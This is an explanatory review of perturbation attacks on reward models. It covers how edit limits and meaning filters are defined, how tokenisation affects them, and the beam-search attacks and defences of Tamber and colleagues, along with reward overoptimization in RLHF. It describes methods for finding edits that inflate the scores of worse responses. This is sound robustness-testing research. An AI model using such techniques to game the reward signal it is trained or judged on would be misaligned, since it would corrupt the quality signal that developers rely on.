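# Edit-distance and meaning-preservation limits in perturbation attacks on reward models

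## What a perturbation attack on a reward model is, and why it needs a limit

A perturbation attack on a reward model searches for a changed version of an existing response that moves the model's score in a way the response's quality does not justify. Researchers use these attacks mainly to measure how much the score depends on things other than quality. For example, if replacing one word with a synonym is enough to put the worse of two answers ahead, the score depends on something other than quality. This measurement assumes that the changed response is still about as good or bad as the original. To justify that assumption, researchers limit how many characters or words the attack may change, or require the meaning to stay close to the original.

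### What a reward model does

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to reflect how good people would find the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. The chatbot, called the policy in this literature, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several candidate answers and to grade finished systems.

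The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction. Developers start from a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a judge chose and one of which the judge rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects the scores to the choices:

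P(y_c ≻ y_r | x) = σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected response and R the reward model. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for the chosen response gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probability. A score of 4.2 therefore means little without the score of another response to the same prompt.

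A reward model's learned score equals the true quality of the response plus an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) describes what happens when a policy is trained on that score. Part of each update comes from true quality and part from the error, and the score alone can't be used to separate them. Training therefore shifts probability towards responses that the reward model overrates, especially kinds that its training data hardly covered.

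Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when responses are optimised against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd). Here α and β are fitted constants, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original policy's. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further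 optimisation lowers it.

More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain achievable with a proxy grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Across that range, √(log M) increases by a factor of only about 1.4. Reward errors will therefore persist for some time, which is a good reason to look for them directly.

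### The attack as a constrained search

Training a policy against a reward model does reveal errors, but it takes a full training run, and the responses at the end differ from those at the start in many ways at once. It can be hard to tell which feature the model overrated. A perturbation attack instead fixes one response y and looks only at texts near it:

maximise R(x, y′) over y′, subject to d(y, y′) ≤ k and s(y, y′) ≥ τ

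The function d is usually the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn y into y′, and k is the edit limit. The function s is an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, often the cosine between two sentence-encoder vectors, and τ is the lowest value the tester accepts. A check that s is at least τ is called a meaning filter. Tests may use one or both constraints.

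The tester wants the edited response y′ to be exactly as good an answer to the prompt x as the original response y. Writing Q for response quality, this means Q(x, y′) = Q(x, y). No program can check this, since a program that computed Q would make the reward model unnecessary. Testers instead use edit distance and measured similarity as proxies for equal quality. Later sections review the empirical evidence on how well these proxies work.

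Without a limit, a higher score would not be evidence of a flaw in the reward model. The search could turn a rejected response, word by word, into the chosen one, or into something better than both, and the score should then rise. A very loose limit only partly solves this problem, while a very tight one excludes many edits that change the score without changing quality, which makes the reward model look more robust than it is.

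This setup comes from work on text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework, builds every attack from four parts: a goal function that checks whether the attack has succeeded, a set of constraints, a transformation that generates possible edits, and a search method that selects among them. Keeping these parts separate helps when comparing results, because a higher success rate can come from a better search or from looser constraints.

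Some attacks reverse the problem by fixing the outcome and minimising the edits. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) defines the classifier version as a search for the smallest change that produces a target class, subject to the rules that make an example realistic in its domain. For a reward model, the equivalent is to minimise d(y, y′) subject to R(x, y′) > R(x, y_c), where y is now the rejected response. The version with a fixed k measures how far a given number of edits can change the score, while the reversed version measures how many edits a given outcome requires. A single figure from one cannot be converted into a figure from the other.

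The limit in a reward-model test is meant to hold quality constant while the score changes, much like a control in an experiment. A particular limit can fairly be criticized for failing to do this, but it does not have to describe a real attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defending against perturbation attacks had mostly studied toy games unrelated to any specific security concern. Their complaint seems to apply to reward models too. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, describe the policy in RLHF as an adversary of the reward model, and that policy has no edit limit. But this mismatch does not prevent a limit from serving as a control.

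### Four kinds of constraint

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorted the constraints in use into four kinds. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and it answers: "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Each edit below breaks one kind of constraint.

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
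|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Boil it for two minutes, then cool it in cold water." |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Boil it for ten minute, then cools it in cold water." |
| Overlap | The characters stay close to the original | "Ten minutes in boiling water, followed by a cold bath, will do it." |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect an alteration | "Seethe it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." |

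Changing "ten" to "two" takes two character substitutions, so it would pass almost any edit limit, but it makes the advice wrong. The version with the cold bath gives the same advice as the original but would fail most edit limits. In the constrained search above, d enforces overlap and s is meant to enforce semantics. Neither grammaticality nor non-suspicion has its own term, so a tester who wants them has to add a grammar checker or human readers.

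Morris and colleagues stress that the constraints an attack needs depend on its purpose. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs clean grammar, while people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered the file and do not mind. For a reward model in training, dropping non-suspicion (the requirement that a text not look altered) would be a mistake, or at least a decision that needs defending, even though there is no reader to deceive. People judging a chatbot's answer mark it down for bad grammar and odd wording, so both are part of the quality that the score is supposed to track.

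### From class labels to graded quality

With a classifier, it is often easy to see that the attack has found an error. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a film review advises readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" switched the classifier's label from negative to positive, though the edited review is still clearly negative. Many edits leave a review negative, and the tester only needs to know that this one did not make it positive.

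Semantic constraints are based on the assumption that a text with the same meaning keeps the same correct output. Morris and colleagues note that this fails if the task is to tell Modern English from Early Modern English, because replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the right answer. Such cases are unusual for classifiers but normal for reward models, because wording is part of what reward models score.

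Quality also comes in degrees. In the experiments of *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), participants gave different quality scores to different types of error, and they judged errors of colour and object type more severely when they had visual context. How much an error matters in a chatbot's answer similarly depends on the prompt. For example, a misspelling matters much more in a reply to someone who asked for proofreading than in a recipe.

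A reward model can be right to change its score after a small edit, but it is hard to say by how much. If two responses have equal scores and a typo lowers one score by 0.2, that response's chance of winning the comparison drops from 50% to about 45% under the Bradley–Terry formula. That penalty may be reasonable or excessive, and no label in the dataset shows which.

In *reWordBench*, a benchmark of altered prompts and responses, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ideally want a response and its same-meaning variant to get similar scores. But putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning and arguably worsens its style, which would justify a lower score, so they look mainly at rankings. In the quotation-mark test, they alter both responses in the same way and check whether the model still ranks the same one first. If the marks lower both scores by the same amount, the ranking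 doesn't change.

The damage does not always cancel out, because a random typo in the one figure that makes an answer correct does more damage than a typo in an answer that was already wrong. The definition in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) requires that people prefer the same response before and after the edit, and that the reward model agree with them before and disagree after. The quality of each response may change, provided the better one remains better. This reversal, called a ranking flip, is easier to defend as a measure than a raw change in score. It is also coarser, because a large unjustified shift in score can occur without a flip when the model starts with a wide margin between the two responses.

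### What the attack is trying to do

An attack can aim to raise the score of a rejected response, lower the score of a chosen one, or change any response's score, and the limit must meet different requirements for each aim.

Attacks that raise the score of a rejected response tolerate careless edits best. Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses from the benchmark RewardBench 2 and counted a success whenever the edited text outscored the chosen response. This shows an error as long as the edited response is still worse than the chosen one. Careless edits tend to make a text worse, which strengthens the finding if the score still goes up.

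When an attack tries to lower the score of a chosen response, accidental damage to the response makes the result harder to interpret, because the score may have fallen because the answer got worse. An edit limit or meaning filter that is strict enough for attacks that raise the scores of rejected responses may therefore be too loose for attacks that lower the scores of chosen ones.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) treat false positives (bad responses with high scores) separately from false negatives (good responses with low scores). Random edits found false positives but not false negatives, and so did prompting a language model to vary listed attributes of a response. A generator guided by the reward model's own scores found both. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the search has to use the reward model being tested. A tester who tries only random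 edits on good responses could easily report that a reward model is robust when it is not.

Some attacks change both responses. One procedure in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* appends a cautionary sentence to the better response and a reassuring one to the worse. If the model's preference then flips, it is unclear which score was wrong. A correct answer may also no longer be the better one if it ends by warning that it could be misleading.

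An attack that aims to move a single response's score requires the most knowledge of quality, because the tester has no second response to compare with and must know which way the score should go. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) runs this kind of test on process reward models, which score the steps of a piece of reasoning. Rephrasing or padding a solution should leave its score unchanged, and the score moved by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of samples in both models tested. Pairing a solution with the wrong question should lower its score. One model's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but the other's mostly stayed close to their original values, which counts as a failure in this test. Tamber and colleagues use a one-sided version, in which they insert an unrelated sentence into a chosen response and count any increase in score as a success. This is sound as long as an irrelevant sentence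 cannot improve an answer, which seems a safe assumption in nearly every case.

These errors do not matter equally once training begins. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed mathematically which outputs gain probability when a policy trains on an imperfect reward. A high score for a bad output can pull the policy towards it. A wrongly low score that falls below the policy's current average reward usually does little harm unless the output was among the best available, and it can speed up learning if the output was mediocre. For RLHF, the first attack to test is therefore one that raises the scores of rejected responses. Lowering the scores of chosen responses matters more when the reward model ranks or filters answers, because a good answer with a low score is then lost.

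Shang and colleagues also prove that a wrong score has a negligible effect if the policy was very unlikely to produce the output in the first place. Many successful perturbations are garbled text that no trained chatbot would write, so by this argument they are better evidence about the reward model than about the training run. But the proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Its guarantee also weakens as training continues, because the threshold for "very unlikely" falls exponentially.

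## Choosing what to count: characters, tokens, words or a share of the text

An edit limit of k = 5 is only meaningful if the tester defines one edit. Five changed characters may be a few typos, while five changed words can rewrite a short answer. Each unit also allows a different set of texts, so two tests with the same k can give quite different attack success rates for the same reward model.

### Edit distance and its variants

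Edit distance treats a text as a sequence of symbols, usually characters. Write D(i, j) for the fewest edits that turn the first i symbols of text a into the first j symbols of text b. Reducing i symbols to nothing takes i deletions, and building j symbols from nothing takes j insertions, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value depends on three neighbours:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

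Here c is 0 if the i-th symbol of a equals the j-th symbol of b, and 1 otherwise. The three options delete a symbol, insert one, and keep or substitute one. The edit distance is the value of D for the two complete texts. For "dose" and "does" the full calculation looks like this:

| | (empty) | d | o | e | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
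| s | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For the bottom right cell, the symbols "e" and "s" differ and all three neighbouring cells contain 1, so the distance is 2. A typist would probably call this one slip. The Damerau–Levenshtein distance also counts it as one, because it treats a swap of two adjacent symbols as a single edit.

Substitution-only distance, also called Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It can be much larger than edit distance. "Stop" becomes "tops" with one deletion and one insertion, but all four positions differ. Substitution-only distance is undefined for texts of different lengths, so a limit of this kind rules out any edit that changes the length, such as doubling a letter.

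Work on robustness guarantees, which prove that no text within the limit changes a model's output, commonly allows only replacements. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) attributes this to the usual method of computing bounds, which needs an input of fixed length. The resulting guarantees therefore don't cover deletions or insertions, such as a stray space. The paper's own method covers all three kinds of edit for small convolutional classifiers. On a dataset of news topics, it verified 38.80% of test examples at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2.

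Token distance uses the same recurrence with tokens as the symbols. Many word-level attacks skip the recurrence and count the original words they replaced. Dividing that count by the number of words in the original gives the percentage of words changed.

Even "character" needs a definition. The Cyrillic letter о looks like the Latin o but has a different number in Unicode, the standard that numbers characters. Swapping one for the other counts as one edit in Unicode characters but two in bytes, because the common UTF-8 encoding stores the Latin letter in one byte and the Cyrillic one in two.

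### Three edits to one medical answer

Suppose a doctor has prescribed a tablet at 5 mg a day. The user asks a chatbot how to take it, and the chatbot answers, "Take 5 mg once a day with food." The answer has 31 characters and 8 words. The table gives the size of three edits to it.

| Edited answer | Characters | Substitutions only | Tokens | Words changed | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
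| "Take 50 mg once a day with food." | 1 | undefined | 1 | 1 (12.5%) | Ten times the dose |
| "Take 5 mg once a day with fоod." (one Cyrillic о) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 (12.5%) | None on screen; a text search for "food" fails |
| "Have 5 mg at one meal each day." | 17 | 21 | 6 | 6 (75%) | None |

The token column assumes that each ordinary word is one token and that the altered "food" splits into three. The dose edit counts as one token change under either of two common ways of tokenising numbers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes tokenisers that keep up to three digits together, where the edit would replace "5" with "50", and others that split every digit, where it would insert a "0".

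The dose change is the smallest edit in tokens, followed by the look-alike letter and then the paraphrase. It is also the most harmful, again followed by the look-alike letter, while the paraphrase is harmless. In characters or words, the dose change and the look-alike letter tie, and the paraphrase is still the largest edit. Any limit that admits the paraphrase therefore also admits the dangerous dose change, whichever of these units is used. A tester can deal with this by forbidding edits to numbers, units of measurement and negations, whatever the limit is.

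### The same limit on short and long answers

A limit of 10% of words allows 2 changes in a 20-word answer and 40 in a 400-word answer. Forty changes could alter every dose, date and "not" in most answers of that length. A fixed limit of 2 words avoids this, but it covers only 0.5% of the longer answer, so the answer's score may barely move. Reward models therefore tend to look brittle on long answers under percentage limits and robust under fixed ones.

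Percentage limits create a rounding problem for very short answers. The tablet answer has eight words, so a 10% limit allows 0.8 of a word. Rounding down to zero rules out every edit in the table, while rounding up to one allows the edit that produces an overdose.

A compromise is to set a fixed limit for each length band. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) allowed 10 character edits on most of their classification datasets and 20 on news articles, which were much longer. Reporting how much of the limit the attacks used also helps. In one comparison by Morris and colleagues, successful synonym attacks on single-sentence film reviews changed 18.9% of the words under loose constraints on meaning and 11.1% under strict ones, or roughly four words and two words in a 20-word sentence.

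### One typo, several tokens

Tokenisers give common words their own token and build rarer strings from pieces. A typo usually turns a common word into a rare string. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives three misspellings of "development", which the tokeniser in that study stores as one token:

| Text | Character distance | Tokens after the edit | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "develoment" | 1 | 3 | 3 |
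| "develfopment" | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "develpoment" | 2 | 4 | 4 |

If "development" and "government" are both single tokens, they are one token apart but five characters apart. A limit of two characters admits all three misspellings and excludes "government", while a limit of one token excludes the misspellings and admits "government". An attack that edits tokens will therefore tend to replace whole words, which is more likely to change the answer's meaning, while an attack that edits characters will tend to produce misspellings.

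The edits that a token limit allows also depend on the model's tokeniser. Altıntaş and colleagues show "doctro", a typo for "doctor", splitting into two tokens under GPT-4o's tokeniser and three under Llama 3.2's. A limit of two tokens would let a tester try this typo on a reward model that uses the first tokeniser but not on one that uses the second. Anyone comparing reward models with different tokenisers should set the limit in characters or words, or count tokens with the same tokeniser throughout.

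The number of tokens a misspelled word is split into is a poor guide to how much damage the typo does. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokeniser, and gave them easy multiple-choice questions with and without errors. English typos lowered accuracy by 24% of its original value with GPT-4o's tokeniser but by only 8% with Llama 3.2's, even though Llama 3.2's split "doctro" into more tokens. Replacing "week" with "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly, although each word has its own token. Look-alike letters lowered accuracy by between 3% and 28%, depending on the tokeniser. The study tested small language models, not reward models, and its English set has only 40 base questions. But reward models start from language models and use their tokenisers, so similar differences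 seem likely.

When a typo changes a reward score, it may be hard to tell whether the misspelling or the new token boundaries caused the change. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes a control that a reward-model test could also use. The typo "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg", so the control feeds the model the correct word "young" as two tokens, "y" and "oung". The character distance is 0 because the text is unchanged, but the token distance is 2. If the score changes just as much under the control, the token boundaries explain the change.

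### How many texts a limit admits

The number of permitted texts grows very quickly with k. Take a response of 200 words in which each word has 10 acceptable substitutes. The number of texts with exactly r changed words is C(200, r) × 10^r, where C(200, r) is the number of ways to choose r words from 200.

| Words changed | Ways to choose the words | Candidate texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
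| 2 | 19,900 | 1.99 million |
| 5 | about 2.5 billion | about 2.5 × 10^14 |

A tester can score all 2,000 one-word edits in one sitting. Scoring every five-word edit at a million texts per second would take about eight years. With character edits, exhaustive search becomes slow at a smaller number of edits. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues show that a text of n characters has at most (A + 1)(2n + 1) versions within one edit, where A is the size of the alphabet. For a 1,200-character response and the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, this limit is about 230,000 versions.

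Most attacks therefore try only a tiny fraction of the edits the limit allows, often by making the best single edit, keeping it and looking for the next. If an attack fails at k = 1 after the tester has scored every candidate, no allowed single edit succeeds, but a failure at k = 5 usually shows only that this search found nothing. Reports need to state the search effort as well as the limit. More search does not always change the result much. When Morris and colleagues switched to a search that used about 160 times as many model queries, under the same strict constraints, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 12.0%.

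A character limit is incomplete without a list of the characters an attack may insert, because the choice of characters can matter more than the number of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a sentiment classifier that had a defence against misspellings. Under five common rules, such as leaving the first letter of each word alone and using only lowercase English letters, the attack succeeded on 0.96% of examples. When they dropped only the lowercase rule, it succeeded on 98.09%.

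### Added text

None of these counts measures insertions well. Suppose the chatbot adds "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure." to the tablet answer. Every original word is still there, and the advice is, if anything, better. But the edit distance equals the length of the addition, 39 characters including the space before it, which is more than twice the distance of the paraphrase. A count of replaced words gives 0, while a word-level edit distance gives 7.

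It is better to give added text its own limit, specifying how many tokens or words may be added, in how many places, and whether the original must stay intact. Keeping the original intact does not guarantee equal quality, since appending "Ignore the advice above" would also leave it intact.

*Reward Under Attack* uses a limit of this kind in an attack on process reward models. For k = 1, 50 and 100, the attack searched for one sequence of k tokens that raised the average score of eight flawed solutions when added to all of them. The solutions were to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A second set of eight solutions, to problems from AIME 2025, tested whether the same tokens worked on solutions not used in the search. The table gives the average scores on this held-out set, on a scale from 0 to 1.

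| Process reward model | Nothing added | k = 1 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The result for the smaller Skywork model is strong evidence of a flaw. The added tokens tripled the score on solutions not used in the search, even though they were mostly formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore", which cannot repair a wrong solution. With a limit of one token, the model would have looked nearly robust.

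The figures for the other two models are harder to interpret. On the eight solutions used in the search, the Qwen model scored 0.658 with nothing added and 0.437 with the 100 tokens that the search had chosen to raise its score. An attacker who may add up to 100 tokens can also add none, so the highest score within that limit is at least 0.658. Because the search did worse than adding nothing, its failure is weak evidence that no harmful addition exists. *Reward Under Attack* attributes the result to how this model's total score is calculated. The total is the lowest score of any step, so raising the score of one step does little if another falls.

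The added tokens also went in different positions, after the solution for the Skywork models and between the question and the solution for Qwen. Qwen identifies the first wrong step, so anything added after that step would not affect its result. Each position is a sensible choice for its model, but the comparison between Skywork and Qwen mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the position. Sixteen solutions is also a small sample for ranking models.

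### Which unit suits which test

Characters are the natural unit for typing noise. A swap of neighbouring characters counts as one edit, and a cap on edits per word keeps words readable. Morris and colleagues similarly note that a maximum edit distance is useful when the attacker is willing to misspell words. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses both tokens and characters. It picks a random number of tokens, on average proportional to the length of the text, and makes one typo in each by doubling a letter or replacing it with one from a neighbouring key. With 400 eligible tokens and a rate of 5%, a text gets 20 typos on average, usually between about 11 and 29. This variation is acceptable when estimating average behaviour but not when enforcing a strict limit. In programming tasks the typos go only into the written description, and the same rule would suit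 responses that contain code.

For synonym substitutions, the number and percentage of words changed are better measures than character distance, which depends on a synonym's spelling and has little to do with its meaning. In the news experiments of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the synonym attack TextFooler changed texts by an average of 53.18 characters, against 3.68 for their own character attack. A limit of 20 characters would have excluded most typical TextFooler results before anyone checked their meaning.

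Good results against character edits do not carry over to word edits, or the reverse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on character attacks, and the success rate of such attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while that of word-replacement attacks stayed at about 95%. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found a similar difference in reward models. It tests 26 of them on chat questions, measuring whether an edit lowers their confidence in the better response. Character noise in the prompt caused a statistically significant drop in 11 models, and synonyms in the responses did so in 20. One small model, internlm2-1.8b-reward, had a clear drop with character noise but no significant one with synonyms, while URM-LLaMa-3-8B had the opposite pattern. Part of the difference may arise because the character noise changed the prompt and the synonyms changed the responses.

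For appended text, the tester should count the added tokens, fix their position and leave the original unchanged. A percentage of the text is a useful second figure, because 100 tokens are a small part of a long proof but most of a short answer. None of these units suits full paraphrases, which need limits based on meaning because even a faithful paraphrase changes most of the words.

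## How many edits it takes to flip a reward model

A tester can let an attack run and count the edits it needs to flip a ranking, instead of setting a small edit limit. By this measure, a reward model that flips after 50 edits is more brittle than one that flips after 300. In February 2026, Tamber and colleagues reported both this count and the attack success rate for reward models with and without training against attacks.

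### How the test worked

Tamber and colleagues took prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones. They dropped every prompt on which any model under evaluation already scored a rejected response above the chosen one. They then drew 100 of the remaining prompts and used them for every model, which gave 300 rejected responses to attack. An attack succeeded if the edited response outscored the chosen one, and because of the filter, every success flipped a ranking the model had originally got right. The filter also favours prompts on which the models had a clear preference, so flips on ordinary prompts would probably take fewer edits.

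Tamber and colleagues built their main reward model, which has 3 billion parameters, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and attacked it with three kinds of edit. String-level edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Gradient-guided token swaps use the model's gradients to estimate which replacement token would raise the score most, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The third kind replaces words with ones that a masked language model predicts from the surrounding text.

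All three attacks use beam search, which develops several promising versions of a text at once. At each step, the search makes 16 edited variants of each of 16 versions of the rejected response and scores all 256. It keeps the best 16, up to 8 of which can be carried over unchanged from the previous step. The search ends when a version outscores the chosen response, or after 512 steps, so it can score as many as 131,072 candidates for a single rejected response. Testing one reward model with the gradient-guided attack took about 24 hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre processor.

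### One defence, three verdicts

Tamber and colleagues also trained a defended version of the model. During training, they randomly applied one of three changes to each response: a string-level edit, a gradient-guided swap or an inserted sentence. They penalised the model whenever the altered text outscored the original. They combined this with small worst-case shifts to the vectors that represent the tokens. The table compares the two versions.

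| Edits allowed | Undefended: success rate | Undefended: mean steps | Defended: success rate | Defended: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String-level edits | 93.3% | 97.9 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 93.8 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Swaps proposed by a masked language model | 99.3% | 48.6 | 97.0% | 83.1 |

A tester who tried only string-level edits would find that the defence stopped about a third of the attacks that used to succeed. Against masked-language-model swaps, the defence protected only 7 of the 300 responses and would look nearly useless. The gap was larger for a model that Tamber and colleagues trained heavily on string-level edits alone, with string-level attacks succeeding on 29.7% of its responses and masked-language-model swaps on 95.0%.

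One likely reason is that the defended model never saw masked-language-model swaps in training. Some protection carried over between the other kinds of edit. Heavy training on gradient-guided swaps alone lowered the success rate of string-level attacks to 30.3%, almost as far as training on string-level edits did. Training on paraphrases barely helped against any of the three kinds of attack.

Masked-language-model swaps still succeeded almost every time against the defended model, but they needed about 70% more steps, an improvement that the success rates don't show. The main argument for counting edits is that success rates no longer separate one model from another when an attack has enough time to succeed nearly always. Tamber and colleagues chose a large search budget for this reason, and they warn against reading the high success rates as proof that the training failed.

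Step counts are comparable only within a row of the table, because a masked-language-model step replaces a whole word or token, while a string-level step may change one character.

The attacks had no meaning filter, and only the number of steps limited editing. No person or second model checked whether the edited response was still worse than the chosen one, so the success rates depend on the assumption that it was. This assumption is usually safe for string-level edits, which rarely improve a response. Tamber and colleagues describe the results of string-level and gradient-guided edits as mostly nonsensical.

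The assumption is weaker for the masked language model, whose swaps produce much more readable text. Eighty fluent word swaps can turn a short response into a different answer, and in one published example the edits added warnings about the response's own content. The 97.0% is therefore an upper bound on this search's rate of valid successes. Part of the gap between 62.7% and 97.0% could come from responses that improved. In this respect, the lower success rates for string-level edits are better evidence of a flaw.

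### Whether failed attacks enter the averages

According to the paper's main text, an attack that has not succeeded after 512 steps is recorded as 512. But the caption of the results table describes the reported figure as the average number of steps "for a successful attack", which would exclude failures.

The mean step counts probably include failed attacks. Against the model with heavy string-level training, string-level attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time, with a mean of 408 steps. If that mean covered only successes, most of them would have had to come late in a search that stops at 512 steps. If it also covers failures, those contribute 0.703 × 512 ≈ 360 steps to the mean, and the successful attacks averaged about 161 steps, which is much more plausible.

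On that reading, the mean for successful attacks can be recovered from the published figures. With p for the success rate, m for the published mean and s for the mean over successes:

m = p·s + (1 − p)·512, so s = (m − 512(1 − p)) / p

| Edits allowed | Undefended: published mean | Undefended: successes only | Defended: published mean | Defended: successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String-level edits | 97.9 | 68 | 276 | 135 |
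| Gradient-guided token swaps | 93.8 | 73 | 272 | 141 |
| Swaps proposed by a masked language model | 48.6 | 45 | 83.1 | 70 |

For string-level edits, the defence multiplies the mean number of steps by 2.8 when failed attacks are included and by 2.0 when they are excluded. Excluding failures drops the responses that were hardest to flip, so a defence that made the hard cases impossible could lower the mean and make the model look more brittle. Including failures makes the mean depend on the step cap. If the cap were 1,024 steps and no further attack succeeded, the defended model's mean for string-level edits would rise from 276 to about 467 without any change in the model.

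Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that these patients survived longer than the observed time, and they call such data right-censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies their methods to language models under attack. It fits survival models by maximising a right-censored likelihood, which treats an attack that never succeeded as "longer than the observed time" rather than as a success at the cap.

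A test that caps every response at the same number of steps can use a simpler measure, a curve showing the share of responses flipped by each step. If at least half the attacks succeed, the curve gives the median number of steps to a flip, and raising the cap does not change that median. The curve would also give the success rate at a limit of 5 or 20 steps, which is closer to the edit limits most tests use. That rate cannot be calculated from the published means and final success rates.

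### Steps are not edit distance

A step count records how many rounds the search went through, while edit distance compares only the first and last texts. The two differ when a later edit changes something that an earlier edit already changed. Suppose a search edits the word "cool" one letter at a time:

| Step | Word | Edit distance from "cool" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cool | 0 |
| 1 | coal | 1 |
| 2 | coat | 2 |
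| 3 | boat | 3 |
| 4 | boot | 2 |

At step 4 the distance falls, because replacing the "a" with an "o" happens to restore a letter of the original word.

Over a long search, the number of edits can far exceed the edit distance. In one example from Tamber and colleagues, a rejected response outscored the chosen one after 4,295 string-level edits to its final part. That part started at under 900 characters and ended shorter. Edit distance can't exceed the length of the longer text, so it was below 900, less than a quarter of the number of edits.

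The number of steps can also understate edit distance. Duplicating "thermometer" is one string-level step but adds 12 characters, including the space. But the winning text may have gone through fewer edits than steps, because the search may carry unchanged versions forward.

In some other attacks, the number of steps equals the number of changed words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods for attacks on text classifiers and let each search modify a word only once. In a greedy search under that rule, 12 substitutions change 12 words, so a cap of 12 steps would also cap the number of changed words at 12. A cap of 512 steps hardly limits the final text of a 200-word response if the search can edit it repeatedly.

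Researchers who report edit distance should compute it directly between the original response and the text that flips the reward model. It helps to first undo each edit in turn and leave it undone if the flip remains, because a long search tends to accumulate edits that no longer matter. The resulting distance is still an upper bound on the minimum. A flip at distance 40 proves that 40 edits are enough, but a beam search tries too few texts to rule out a flip with 39.

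### Search effort can make a defence look better than it is

Tamber and colleagues show in an appendix how much the edit budget matters, though they tested a retriever, which scores how relevant a passage is to a search query, rather than a reward model. The attack made string-level edits to an irrelevant passage and succeeded if the passage ranked first. The defended retriever had been heavily trained against such edits.

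| Search budget | Candidate texts per passage, at most | Undefended retriever | Defended retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 versions, 8 variants each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 versions, 16 variants each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The defence appears to stop nearly nine in ten of the otherwise successful attacks at the smaller budget, but it stops only about two in ten when the attack tries 16 times as many candidates. A tester with only the smaller budget would have had no sign that the first result overstated the defence's strength, since a 72% success rate against the undefended model suggests a capable attack.

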